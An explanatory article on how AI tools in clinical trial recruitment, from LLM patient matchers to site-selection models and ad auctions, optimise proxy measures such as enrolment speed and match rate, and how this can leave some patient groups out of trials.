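# Proxy objectives in AI-driven clinical trial recruitment and who ends up enrolled

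## How do people get into a clinical trial, and where does AI come in?

Clinical trial recruitment is the work of finding people who qualify for a medical study and asking them to join. Drug companies and hospitals now use AI systems to help choose hospitals, aim advertisements, search medical records and answer patients' questions. Developers and buyers usually judge these systems by how quickly a trial fills and how well the patients they find fit its rules. Both measures are proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that a developer sets a system to improve because the real goal is hard to measure. The real goal of a trial is a valid answer about the people who will later receive the treatment, reached with fair access and voluntary consent. A system that does well on the proxies can do badly or well on this goal, and some recruitment tools have found more patients from groups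 that trials usually miss.

### The trial and the people who run it

A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to either the new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or standard care. The groups should therefore be alike on average in everything but the treatment, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by luck suggests that the treatment caused it. Whether the participants resemble the wider population of patients depends on who enrols, which randomisation does not change.

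The sponsor, often a drug company, starts the trial and has overall responsibility for it, but frequently hires a contract research organisation to manage the work. The trial takes place at sites, mostly hospitals and clinics. At each site, an investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for the trial there, while coordinators read charts, phone patients and book tests. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must review and approve research on people before it begins.

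That plan, the protocol, contains the eligibility criteria: inclusion criteria that a participant must meet and exclusion criteria that rule a person out. Some confirm that the person has the disease, and others keep out people whom the drug might harm. Tufts University figures put the average pivotal phase III trial (the late, large kind that supports an application for approval) at 35 criteria, 737 patients and 106 sites, up from 31 criteria, 597 patients and 65 sites ten years earlier. The figures appear in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), slides from a meeting held by CTTI, a US public-private partnership on trial methods. Each site now contributes about seven patients, down from about nine.

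### One patient's way through the funnel

The enrolment funnel is the series of steps that narrows everyone with a disease down to the people enrolled in a trial: reached, prescreened, approached, consented, screened, enrolled. As a hypothetical example, Ruth is 74 and has heart failure, and a trial is testing a new drug for it.

The trial first has to reach Ruth. The sponsor decides which hospitals take part and where to advertise. If Ruth's hospital is not a site and she never sees an advertisement, she will not be enrolled, even though nobody has made a decision about her individually.

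Suppose her hospital does take part. A coordinator then prescreens patients, checking their records for likely eligibility before anyone contacts them. The protocol asks for an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 40% or less. Ruth's last measurement is in a letter from another clinic, so the coordinator may well miss it. Reading one chart took about 20 minutes at a Texas centre studied in *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026). Coordinators are also scarce. *Real-World Experience on Why Research Flatlines* describes a Florida hospital department with seven coordinators and more than 200 active trials.

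If the record looks promising, the investigator or Ruth's cardiologist decides whether to approach her. A doctor may think she is too frail for the extra visits, or the phone call may go to voicemail.

Ruth decides whether to consent. Many people say no at this point. *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) covers 388 publicly funded trials, nearly all in the UK, and reports that in the median trial, 72% of eligible people consented and were randomised.

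Ruth then goes through screening, with new blood tests and a heart scan. If her kidneys work less well than the protocol allows, she is a screen failure, meaning someone who consents to screening but turns out to be ineligible. In the Tufts figures that CTTI published, 66% of people screened for mid- and late-stage heart and metabolic trials in 2023 enrolled, down from 84% in 2019.

Finally the investigator confirms that Ruth meets every criterion, and a computer assigns her to a group. Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials, leaves that confirmation to the investigator, and Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* that a site cannot delegate it to software. Ruth can still leave later. In a survey reported in *Enrollment Performance* (Getz, 2012), the average trial screened 928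 people, enrolled 622 and kept 516 to the end. These figures start at screening, so they leave out everyone whom the sites passed over in the records or never reached.

### Why sponsors want speed

Delay costs money, though less than the industry long believed. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) divides the sales of 645 drugs by their days on the market and estimates that each day of delay loses about $800,000 in sales. It also uses the budgets of 447 trials to estimate that running a phase II or III trial costs about $40,000 a day. The sales figure is shaky, since a 2024 journal article by the same three researchers gave $500,000 (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Time is money*, 2024). Both estimates are far below the $4–5 million that people in the industry still cite, which comes from 1993 estimates for the best-selling drugs of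 the time. Both also measure sales rather than profit, and only for drugs that reached the market. If a drug later fails, a slow trial has cost its sponsor only the running expenses.

Trials can lose time when sites enroll too few patients. Getz collected data on nearly 16,000 sites in 151 trials that ran between 2008 and 2010. Eleven per cent of the sites enrolled nobody, and Tufts CSDD's *89% of trials meet enrollment, but timelines slip, half of sites under-enroll* (2013) reports that another 37% missed their targets. Only 47% of the trials finished enrolling on schedule.

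Things seem to have improved since. By 2019 the share on or ahead of schedule had reached 77%, according to Tufts CSDD's *Drug Developers Are Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* (2020), and *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) also reports timelines shorter than planned. These results call for some caution, because Getz found that companies had trouble working out how often they had moved their own deadlines. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that 80% of trials miss their enrolment deadlines, which also appears in CTTI's 2025 slides, on a page from the pharmacy chain Walgreens that cites no study.

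Some trials never finish. *Learning from failure* describes the design of a study that followed trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada in the early 2000s. *Factors Associated with Clinical Research Recruitment in a Pediatric Academic Medical Center* reports that 253 of the 1,017 protocols (24.9%) stopped early. Briel, Speich and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of randomized controlled trials discontinued or revised for poor recruitment*, name poor recruitment as the main cause of early stopping. Recruitment speed therefore matters for a reason unrelated to sales, since the people already in a trial joined on the understanding that it would produce knowledge.

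Some parties to a trial feel the pressure more than others. Participants at CTTI's *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #1* (2024) said that sponsors often put speed and cost first, sites may put patient care first, and contract research organisations bill by the hour.

### Where the tools sit

Sponsors and recruiters use AI before Ruth enters the funnel. Sponsors have traditionally chosen trial sites by checking their past performance and then sending them questionnaires, but *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* notes that sites tend to overestimate how many patients they can recruit. Site-selection models instead use health records and past trial data to estimate each site's pool of patients, and rank the sites accordingly. AI is also used to target advertisements at this step. Recruitment campaigns once relied on newspapers,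 radio and television, whereas an online platform predicts which users are likely to respond and shows them the advertisement.

Most research concerns the middle of the recruitment process, where possible patients are found, screened and matched with trials. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024 in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*. Thirty used AI to find groups of possible patients in records, 20 screened individual patients, and 16 matched patients with trials. The evidence is limited because 77% of the studies were retrospective and fewer than half applied the tool to an actual trial.

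Outreach and consent assistants come next. These chatbots contact patients, explain a study or answer questions about the consent form. Wójcik and colleagues describe one, RESPECT, that draws its answers from approved source documents and can decline questions outside them.

Some AI tools are meant to keep people in a trial after they enroll. Yin and colleagues counted 11 studies of AI support for adherence, including phone apps that check whether participants take their doses. But in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that used AI to predict dropout in clinical trials and found none.

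### How a language-model matcher works

Older search software handled coded data, such as age or a laboratory value, well. But much of the information that determines eligibility is in free-text notes, and the eligibility criteria are also written in prose. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text, can process both. Coordinators use matching to find patients for a trial, and patients or referring doctors use it to find trials for a particular person.

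TrialGPT, an influential early example, starts with the patient. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and described it in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*.

The first step is to shorten the list of trials. GPT-4 reads a short patient summary and generates up to 32 keywords in order of importance. Two search engines, one matching exact words and the other matching meaning, then rank the trials for every keyword. A trial at rank *r* for the *i*-th keyword earns 1 / (*i* × (*r* + 20)) points, and its score is the sum over all keywords and both engines. First place for the top keyword is worth 1/21 of a point from each engine, and first place for the second keyword is worth half that. In tests, the top-ranked 5.5% of the collection included at least 90% of the relevant trials.

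A matcher that starts from a trial has to search the patient's notes instead, which may cover years. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes RECTIFIER, a system for a heart-failure trial. RECTIFIER converts passages of the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each criterion, it retrieves the passages closest in meaning and prompts an LLM to answer yes or no. In Ruth's case, the result depends on whether the system retrieves the passage with her ejection fraction.

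TrialGPT then checks the patient against each criterion in the protocol separately. For each one, it writes a short explanation, lists the numbers of the relevant sentences in the patient summary, and assigns a label. The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Exclusion criteria have a parallel set.

The program then has to combine the labels into one judgment of whether the patient is eligible for the trial. Ghosh and colleagues set out a strict logical rule: a patient is eligible only if every inclusion criterion holds and no exclusion criterion does. Small errors add up under this rule. If a matcher were right on 98% of criteria and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 35 criteria right for only about half of patients. Morrison, Sushil and Young (2025), in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines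 using large language models*, warn that demanding a perfect match often drops people who could still be eligible, and cite a study that did better by giving important criteria more weight. TrialGPT also softens the rule, by calculating the share of criteria met and adding an overall eligibility score from GPT-4, between −100 and 100.

Finally, staff receive the case with the explanations and cited sentences attached for them to check. Jin and colleagues said explicitly that experts should stay involved.

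TrialGPT's results were good for the time. It correctly labeled 87.3% of 1,015 pairs of a patient and a criterion, compared with 88.7–90.0% for individual physicians. Two doctors who screened six realistic made-up cases against six cancer trials worked 42.6% faster with its output. But the 183 patients in the main tests were synthetic, with summaries that averaged between 89 and 156 words. Ruth's hospital record would be far longer and messier.

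Later work has moved towards real records and lower costs. *Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a cancer-trial matcher already in test use at a large US health network. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 studies, 15 of which used at least some real patient data. RECTIFIER's developers cut the cost of screening with GPT-4 from $15.88 to about two cents a patient, largely by retrieving selected passages. Syed and colleagues rebuilt TrialGPT to search for patients for one trial, using a small open model on the hospital's own computers so that no notes left the hospital.

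### What the measures count

Syed and colleagues' test also shows how people score such a tool. Experts read the records of all 149 patients and decided who was eligible for a trial for psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then compared those decisions with the software's.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 135 | 137 |
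| Total | 11 | 138 | 149 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients a system finds, here 9 of 11, or 82%. With so few eligible patients, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 95%. The match rate is the share of flagged patients who meet the criteria, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Overall accuracy, which developers also often report, was about 97%, but a program that flagged nobody would have scored 93%.

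The match rate is much easier to obtain than sensitivity, since staff check the flagged patients anyway. Measuring sensitivity requires someone to read the charts of patients the software passed over, and in ordinary use nobody does. That is why Wójcik and colleagues call the missed patient a largely invisible loss. A wrongly flagged patient is discovered either when a coordinator rereads the chart or, later and at more expense, as a screen failure. One of the three in San Antonio had a recent heart problem that the protocol excluded on safety grounds.

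Enrolments per month is the figure closest to what the sponsor is paying for. Jacques and colleagues found a median of 0.95 participants per site per month in the trials they studied. At a typical site, one extra patient a month would have roughly doubled the rate, regardless of who that patient was.

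## Why can a recruitment system meet its target and still enrol an unrepresentative group?

A recruitment target is usually a number of participants, regardless of who they are, so a system can meet it by enrolling whoever is easiest to enrol. If those people differ from other patients with the disease, the trial fills on time but the enrolled group is unrepresentative, meaning it does not closely resemble the people who have the disease or will use the treatment. Representativeness has to be assessed for specific characteristics, such as age, sex or race, because a group can be typical in one and unusual in another.

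### What speed and match rate leave out

Besides a valid answer, fair access and voluntary consent, a trial's real goal includes finishing in time for the answer to be useful.

Enrolment speed mostly indicates whether a trial will finish on time. Fast enrolment also helps the trial produce a valid answer, because an estimate from too few people is too uncertain to act on. But speed doesn't measure who enrols or whether they understood the consent form. It is an imperfect guide even to finishing on time, since people who later drop out still count as enrolled.

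The match rate covers only the patients a system flags. In a trial open to both sexes, software that flagged only eligible men would have a match rate of 100%.

Research on recruitment methods has had similar gaps. The systematic review *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* primarily measures effects on recruitment, and only its latest update added retention and participants' equity and diversity characteristics as outcomes. In *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Qian (2026) proposes judging recruitment on several measures together, including screening time, agreement with experts about eligibility, cost and differences between groups. The proposal is conceptual and includes no new data. One of its measures, the share of people who consent when asked, needs careful interpretation because both clearer explanations and pressure can raise it.

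### Goodhart's law

A system can meet the goal its owners set without doing what they want. This mismatch between the goal and what they want is called objective misspecification. A small mismatch may do little harm until the proxy is strongly optimised, which amplifies the mismatch, as *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, explains. This effect is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

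*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples involve wind speeds, school tests and snakes, but each form has a counterpart in recruitment.

Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, *M* = *G* + noise, where *M* is the proxy and *G* is the goal. When *M* is high, *G* is probably high, but the noise probably is too, so *G* tends to fall short of *M*. Suppose a sponsor ranks hospitals by how many patients they recruited in earlier trials, which puts both good sites and lucky ones at the top. If real differences and luck contribute equally to the spread, and both follow a bell curve, a site that beat the average by two patients a month should beat it by only one next time.

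*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since a statistician can adjust the forecast downwards. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both views can hold, because the sponsor still picks some of the wrong sites after the forecast is corrected. The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that bell-curve errors do only limited damage, while errors with a heavier tail than the goal can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. This could happen if a few hospitals' databases contained enormous numbers of duplicate patients, because the sites with the largest apparent pools would then mostly be the ones with the worst records.

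Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection picks cases so unusual that the usual relationship between a proxy and its target no longer holds. This could happen with hospital visits. Schwinne, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming research recruitment*, studied 23,700 patients whom Emory Healthcare in Atlanta invited to ten studies through its online patient portal. The odds of replying were 2.2 times as high for patients with at least five visits a year as for those with one or none. A system that learned this pattern and ranked patients by number of visits would start with people who attend every week, many of whom may be too ill to join a trial.

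In the causal form, trying to raise the proxy weakens its link with the goal. A person who signs a consent form after a full discussion usually intends to stay, so enrolment predicts completion. If a sponsor raises enrolment by rushing the discussion of the trial's burdens, more people sign, but the number willing to stay for two years of visits does not change. Enrolment then predicts completion less well.

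In the adversarial form, another party has goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A sponsor that pays an agency for each person enrolled creates a similar incentive. The agency earns more by skipping patients who need an interpreter or a lift to the hospital, because those patients take longer to enrol.

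These forms often occur together, and they matter more as the optimisation gets stronger. Software that ranks every patient in a hospital's records can select very strongly, whereas a coordinator who phones eligible patients in alphabetical order selects almost not at all.

### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

The best-known medical precedent concerns care rather than research. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Outsiders can rarely inspect such software, but these researchers had its inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was built to predict and data on what later happened to the patients.

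The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted each patient's medical spending over the next year as a stand-in for health need, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

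At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later spending was $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient.

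The bias arose because spending did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

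The researchers simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This often-quoted figure depends on knowing how ill people turned out to be, which is impossible when making a real forecast. The team also trained new models on the same data, which give a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting illness was less effective at identifying high spending, since the group chosen this way accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

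Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected from a random draw within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the greatest predicted illness within those bands would have given 26.9%. This matters for trial recruitment because developers often offer human review as the safeguard. A coordinator who checks flagged charts can remove ineligible people but cannot easily add back those ranked too low to be flagged.

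Past enrolment has the same weakness as past spending, because it depends partly on who had access. The comparison is limited, though, because extra nursing almost always benefits the person who receives it, whereas a place in a trial brings burdens and risks, so a patient whom the software passes over has not necessarily lost out.

### A thousand eligible patients

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients eligible for a trial, 700 in group A and 300 in group B. If staff approach them, 30% of group A and 15% of group B will enrol. Staff have time to approach 400 people.

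If staff work in random order, they will approach about 280 people from A and 120 from B, and enrol 84 and 18 respectively. Suppose instead that software ranks patients by predicted enrolment and can distinguish them only by group. It places every patient in A ahead of every patient in B, so staff approach 400 people from A and enrol 120. Total enrolment rises by 18%, from 102 to 120, while B's share falls from 18% to zero. The match rate is 100% in both cases, because everyone on the list is eligible. A sponsor looking only at speed and match rate would see an improvement.

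When staff approached patients in random order, total enrolment was a fair guide to enrolment from B, because each further 100 approaches brought in about 21 people from A and four or five from B. The ranking broke that link, which puts this case closest to the causal form of Goodhart's law. The ranking had this effect only because staff stopped after 400 approaches. If they had approached all 1,000 patients, the order would have made no difference.

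Approaching patients in random order also underrepresents group B, so it is not a neutral benchmark. B makes up 30% of eligible patients but only 18% of those enrolled, because its members agree half as often as members of group A. To enrol a group that was 30% B, staff would need to approach about 185 people from B and 215 from A. They would enrol about 92 people in total, 10% fewer than with random order.

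Real scores overlap between groups, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose half of A would enrol at a rate of 40% and half at 20%, while a quarter of B would enrol at 30% and the rest at 10%. The group averages are the same as before, but the ranking now puts a quarter of B above half of A. The overlap can even favour B. If a third of B would enrol at 45% and the rest not at all, B's average is still 15%, but the patients in the hospital most likely to enrol all belong to B.

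| How staff choose 400 patients | Approached (A / B) | Enrolled (A / B) | Total enrolled | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 280 / 120 | 84 / 18 | 102 | 18% |
| Ranking by group average | 400 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 | 0% |
| Ranking, a quarter of B at 30% | 350 / 50 | 140 / 15 | 155 | 10% |
| Ranking, a third of B at 45% | 300 / 100 | 120 / 45 | 165 | 27% |

The outcome depends on how many people in each group have high scores, and group averages alone do not settle that.

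*Will they participate?* (Ni, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes a predictor of this kind, developed using 3,345 invitations to 18 trials in a children's emergency department in Cincinnati. In a test on 335 past invitations not used to train the model, 71.5% of the families it picked had consented, compared with 60.7% of those picked at random, a relative improvement of 18%. With other factors held constant, White patients' odds of taking part were 1.31 times those of African American patients.

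The model would probably have skewed enrolment much less than the ranking by group average would have. It advised against only about a fifth of the test cases, and most of its predictive power came from features of the trial, such as whether it required follow-up visits, which are the same for every patient a coordinator might approach about that trial. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, predictions from trial features alone scored 0.72, those from patient and visit data alone scored 0.61, and those from all the data scored 0.73. Ni and colleagues did not measure who would have enrolled under the ranking, and left selection bias to a future study.

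Which recruitment step a system predicts can also change which group benefits. In the Emory study, White patients had 1.7 times the odds of replying to an invitation, but among patients who replied, White patients had 0.85 times the odds of being interested. A system that maximised replies would favour White patients, while one that maximised interest among repliers would slightly disfavour them. Schwinne and colleagues did not think the differences were large enough to raise serious concern about skewed recruitment. However, they could not follow patients through to enrolment, and some of the ten studies were open only to African Americans, which makes the comparison by race hard to interpret.

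Recruiters can use an accurate score in different ways. In *Using supervised machine learning classifiers to estimate likelihood of participating*, Vazquez, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 841,377 invitations sent through ResearchMatch, a US volunteer registry. It scored 0.81 on the same scale, and race was among its most heavily weighted features. The researchers warned that such a model might bias the selection of trial participants, but noted that recruiters could also use it to find people unlikely to join and try harder to reach them.

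### Wrong goals, skewed records and plain error

Group B can be missing from the trial because the system has the wrong goal, because its training records reflect past exclusion, or because its predictions are wrong. People often confuse these faults, partly because the literature uses "label bias" broadly. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines label bias as the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* applies the term to the health-spending case. Separating a badly chosen target from badly recorded answers is useful because they need different fixes.

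A recruitment system can predict perfectly and still produce a bad result if its objective is wrong. The software that ranked the thousand patients by group average had the correct average for both groups. More data would have made it better at finding keen patients, but including group B would still not have been part of its objective. The owner has to change that objective, for instance by adding the make-up of the enrolled group to it.

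Skewed records can undermine a sensible target. A developer may want to find everyone who would join if asked properly, but the records show only who joined when asked in the usual way, and some people may never have been asked. Vazquez and colleagues counted a missing reply as a "no", though they acknowledged that the person's email address might have changed. *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* describes a model trained partly on past recruitment, in which a hospital that had few chances to recruit may look like one that recruits badly. In the thousand-patient example, B's rate of 15% might result from invitations written only in English. Translating them could then change the rate, but a model trained on the old records would not predict the change.

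Survey evidence suggests that such rates may not be fixed. In *Disparities in awareness of and willingness to participate in cancer clinical trials*, 15 of 26 White cancer survivors who had been offered a trial accepted, compared with 10 of 59 Black survivors. Only 52% of the Black respondents had heard of cancer trials, compared with 80% of the White respondents, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of information rather than settled preference. *Prostate cancer patients' self-reported participation in research* found the opposite difference among 855 men in California, where African Americans had 2.5 times the odds of reporting that they had taken part in some kind of research. A model trained on patients from one study could mislead recruiters about patients in the other.

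Prediction error is the most familiar of these faults. In their test, Ni and colleagues found 16 cases in which the model predicted a refusal but the family had consented. Ten of the 16 patients were African American. All the errors came from trials with very low consent rates, and the researchers suspected that the model had given race and trial features too much weight. Sixteen cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how errors can fall unevenly. The bias checklist describes a stroke model open to uneven error for another reason. It used colon cancer screening and sinusitis as predictors, although they mainly identify people who see doctors often. Better data and models can reduce mistakes like these.

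A developer can tell the faults apart by imagining a perfect forecast of who would enrol under current practice, which would eliminate prediction error. If group B were still missing, the developer would have to examine the goal or how staff had been approaching B.

### Why speed is part of the real goal

Slow trials harm patients too. While a trial recruits, people go without a new drug that may work, and doctors keep prescribing a standard treatment that may be useless or harmful. Knapen and colleagues report that slow recruitment ends 20–40% of cancer trials early, and that even completed trials overrun their planned recruitment time by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

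A trial that enrols too few participants may not show whether a treatment works, and then it helps no group of patients, even if its participants were perfectly representative. If researchers plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect but enrol only half the planned participants, that chance drops to about 50%.

Suppose the thousand-patient trial needs 120 participants before its funding runs out. Random order would leave it 18 short, while ranking patients by group average would fill it. If the treatment works equally well in both groups, patients in B will benefit from the result even though none of them took part. If it works differently in B, the result could mislead their doctors. Researchers often don't know which is true when recruitment begins, so they can't assume that the faster choice is harmless. Even if the result helps B's future patients, that doesn't make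 up for denying its current patients the chance to join.

The case for faster recruitment is strongest when a trial might otherwise fail, but it does not justify every way of recruiting faster. If software saved enough chart-reading time for staff to approach 600 patients in random order instead of 400, they would enrol about 153 people, compared with 120 if they ranked the two groups. Of those 153, 27 would come from B, so B's share would stay at 18%.

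## How can software narrow the pool before anyone is approached?

Everyone in the thousand-patient example was already at a hospital taking part in the trial, and the hospital's records showed they were all eligible. Many people with a disease never reach that stage. Their hospital may not be a trial site, an advertising platform may never show them the notice, or their records may lack a fact the software needs.

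### Choosing hospitals by how fast they recruited before

Sponsors have good reasons to prefer experienced sites, since each site takes time and money to open and some enrol nobody. *Quantifying and visualizing site performance in clinical trials* describes the operational goal as finishing a study "as quickly as possible with as few sites as possible".

According to *Doctor2Vec* (2019), which describes a model for choosing doctors to run trials, the standard way to forecast a site's recruitment was to assume that every doctor would enrol patients at the median rate for their field of medicine. This gave a busy research hospital and a clinic that had never run a trial the same forecast, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

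Srinivasa, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical trial site matching with improved diversity using fair policy learning*, describe a model that does rank them, built with data from IQVIA, a large contract research organisation. It learns from each site's enrolment rate in past trials:

enrolment rate = patients who completed the trial ÷ months of enrolment

The model scores every candidate site for a new trial and picks the top *K*, a number the user sets. During training, its reward is the total enrolment rate of the sites it picked minus the total rate of the sites it left out. Enrolment rates are a better measure than counts of signed consent forms because they exclude participants who drop out. Suppose four sites enrol 4, 3, 1 and 0.5 patients a month, and the model picks two. Picking the two fastest gives a reward of (4 + 3) − (1 + 0.5) = 5.5. Replacing the site that enrols 3 with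 the one that enrols 1 lowers the reward to (4 + 1) − (3 + 0.5) = 1.5. Because the total across all sites is fixed, the reward is always highest for the *K* fastest recruiters, regardless of who their patients are.

Srinivasa and colleagues then added a term for racial and ethnic diversity. In tests on 480 past trials, the new version chose different sites and made the mix of patients more diverse without a large fall in expected enrolment. The speed-only version had evidently left out sites that would have recruited almost as well from a more varied population. However, the comparison uses expected enrolment rather than patients actually recruited at sites the model selected.

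*Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* describes a model, developed by the drug company Janssen, that predicts how many patients each US site will enrol. Its inputs include the site's enrolment over the previous five years, its numbers of relevant patients, visits and specialists, its doctors' publications, and the trials it is already running. Many of these favour large hospitals with established research programmes. For both diseases in the study, inflammatory bowel disease and the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the strongest signs that a site would recruit well included research experience, past recruitment and a large number of patients.

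A hospital new to research could score badly for reasons unrelated to its patients, partly because the developers replaced missing values with zero. A yes-or-no input for trial experience might help the model distinguish a site with no history from one that tried and recruited nobody. The patient numbers came from insurance claims, so they exclude uninsured people. The developers could train the model only on sites that a sponsor had already chosen, because other hospitals have no enrolment figures.

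But past enrolment alone was a weak guide. The Janssen team tested a common industry method, which predicts that each site will repeat its own past median. Its predictions had a rank correlation with actual enrolment of only 0.13 for bowel disease and 0.16 for myeloma, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking. In bowel disease, it was off by an average of 2.14 patients per site, while predicting the same number for every site was off by 1.76. The team's best model reached correlations of 0.46 for bowel disease and 0.37 for myeloma.

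This complicates the worry about established sites. Sponsors who choose by reputation and past numbers already favour those sites, on poor evidence. A model that also counts patients could raise the ranking of a hospital that treats many people with the disease but has run few trials. The Janssen team advised sponsors to consider new and diverse sites alongside those with strong records, and not to choose on expected recruitment alone.

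The more serious concern is that a low ranking can perpetuate itself over several trials. If Ruth's hospital ranks low because it has no track record, the sponsor goes elsewhere, and the hospital still has no track record at the next trial. This loop is an inference from how the models learn. Testing it would mean comparing the sites sponsors chose, and the patients those sites enrolled, before and after sponsors adopted a model.

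Outsiders can do little of that work because they lack the data. *PyTrial* (2023), a public collection of software and tests for clinical trial models, could not release real site data or enrolment results because both are proprietary, so its developers simulated the enrolment histories. Yin and colleagues sorted their 121 studies into ten categories, none of them for site selection. In 2024, the Janssen team believed it was the first to predict enrolment by site using machine learning and disease-specific patient data. Some of the published models, including *FRAMM*, were built to improve diversity. *FRAMM* considers both the enrolment history and the racial mix of patients at each site. The unpublished models that sponsors use may not have been built for that purpose.

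### Who sees the advertisement

An advertiser on a social media platform chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members see the ad. Whenever a user's page has room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid doesn't always win, because the platform also considers how relevant it expects each ad to be. The advertiser can ask the platform to maximise views, clicks or later actions such as sign-ups.

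A simplified example shows how this can exclude people. A sponsor advertises the heart-failure trial to all adults near a hospital and bids $2 per click. The platform predicts that 1% of 55-year-olds who see the notice will click, compared with 0.5% of people Ruth's age. Showing it to a 55-year-old is therefore worth 2 cents to the platform on average, and showing it to Ruth is worth 1 cent. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents for either of them, the trial notice wins every auction for the 55-year-olds and loses every auction for Ruth's age group. Her age group never sees the notice, even though the platform predicted that they would click half as often as the 55-year-olds. If the sponsor doubled its bid, the notice would reach both groups.

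The best-known evidence that delivery can skew in this way comes from Facebook. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and recorded who saw them. When they targeted identical advertisements at the same audience and varied only the budget, the share of men among those reached fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. This fits the auction explanation, since advertisers compete harder for some users and an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions.

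An advertisement's content affected who saw it much more than its budget did. With the same target audience, a bodybuilding advertisement could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and a cosmetics advertisement one that was over 90% female. Changing only the picture also shifted delivery. The researchers then made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, although the file still contained the image data. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Users' reactions could not explain the difference, because the advertisements looked the same to them. This suggests that Facebook's software was automatically classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

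Ali and colleagues then tested advertisements for real job openings, targeting all of them identically and asking Facebook to maximise clicks. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers said their results described only their own advertisements, and they did not test notices for medical research. Trial notices could still be skewed in a similar way, because they also have pictures and budgets and run on platforms that try to predict clicks.

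The problem has since appeared on Google Search. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses there. The agency wanted an audience that was half men and half women, to match the state's population, but from April to November 2024 the ads consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke also cite an earlier California campaign for a food benefit that reached too few Spanish speakers. Public health notices resemble these campaigns because the advertiser wants to reach people fairly but pays a platform that optimizes for responses.

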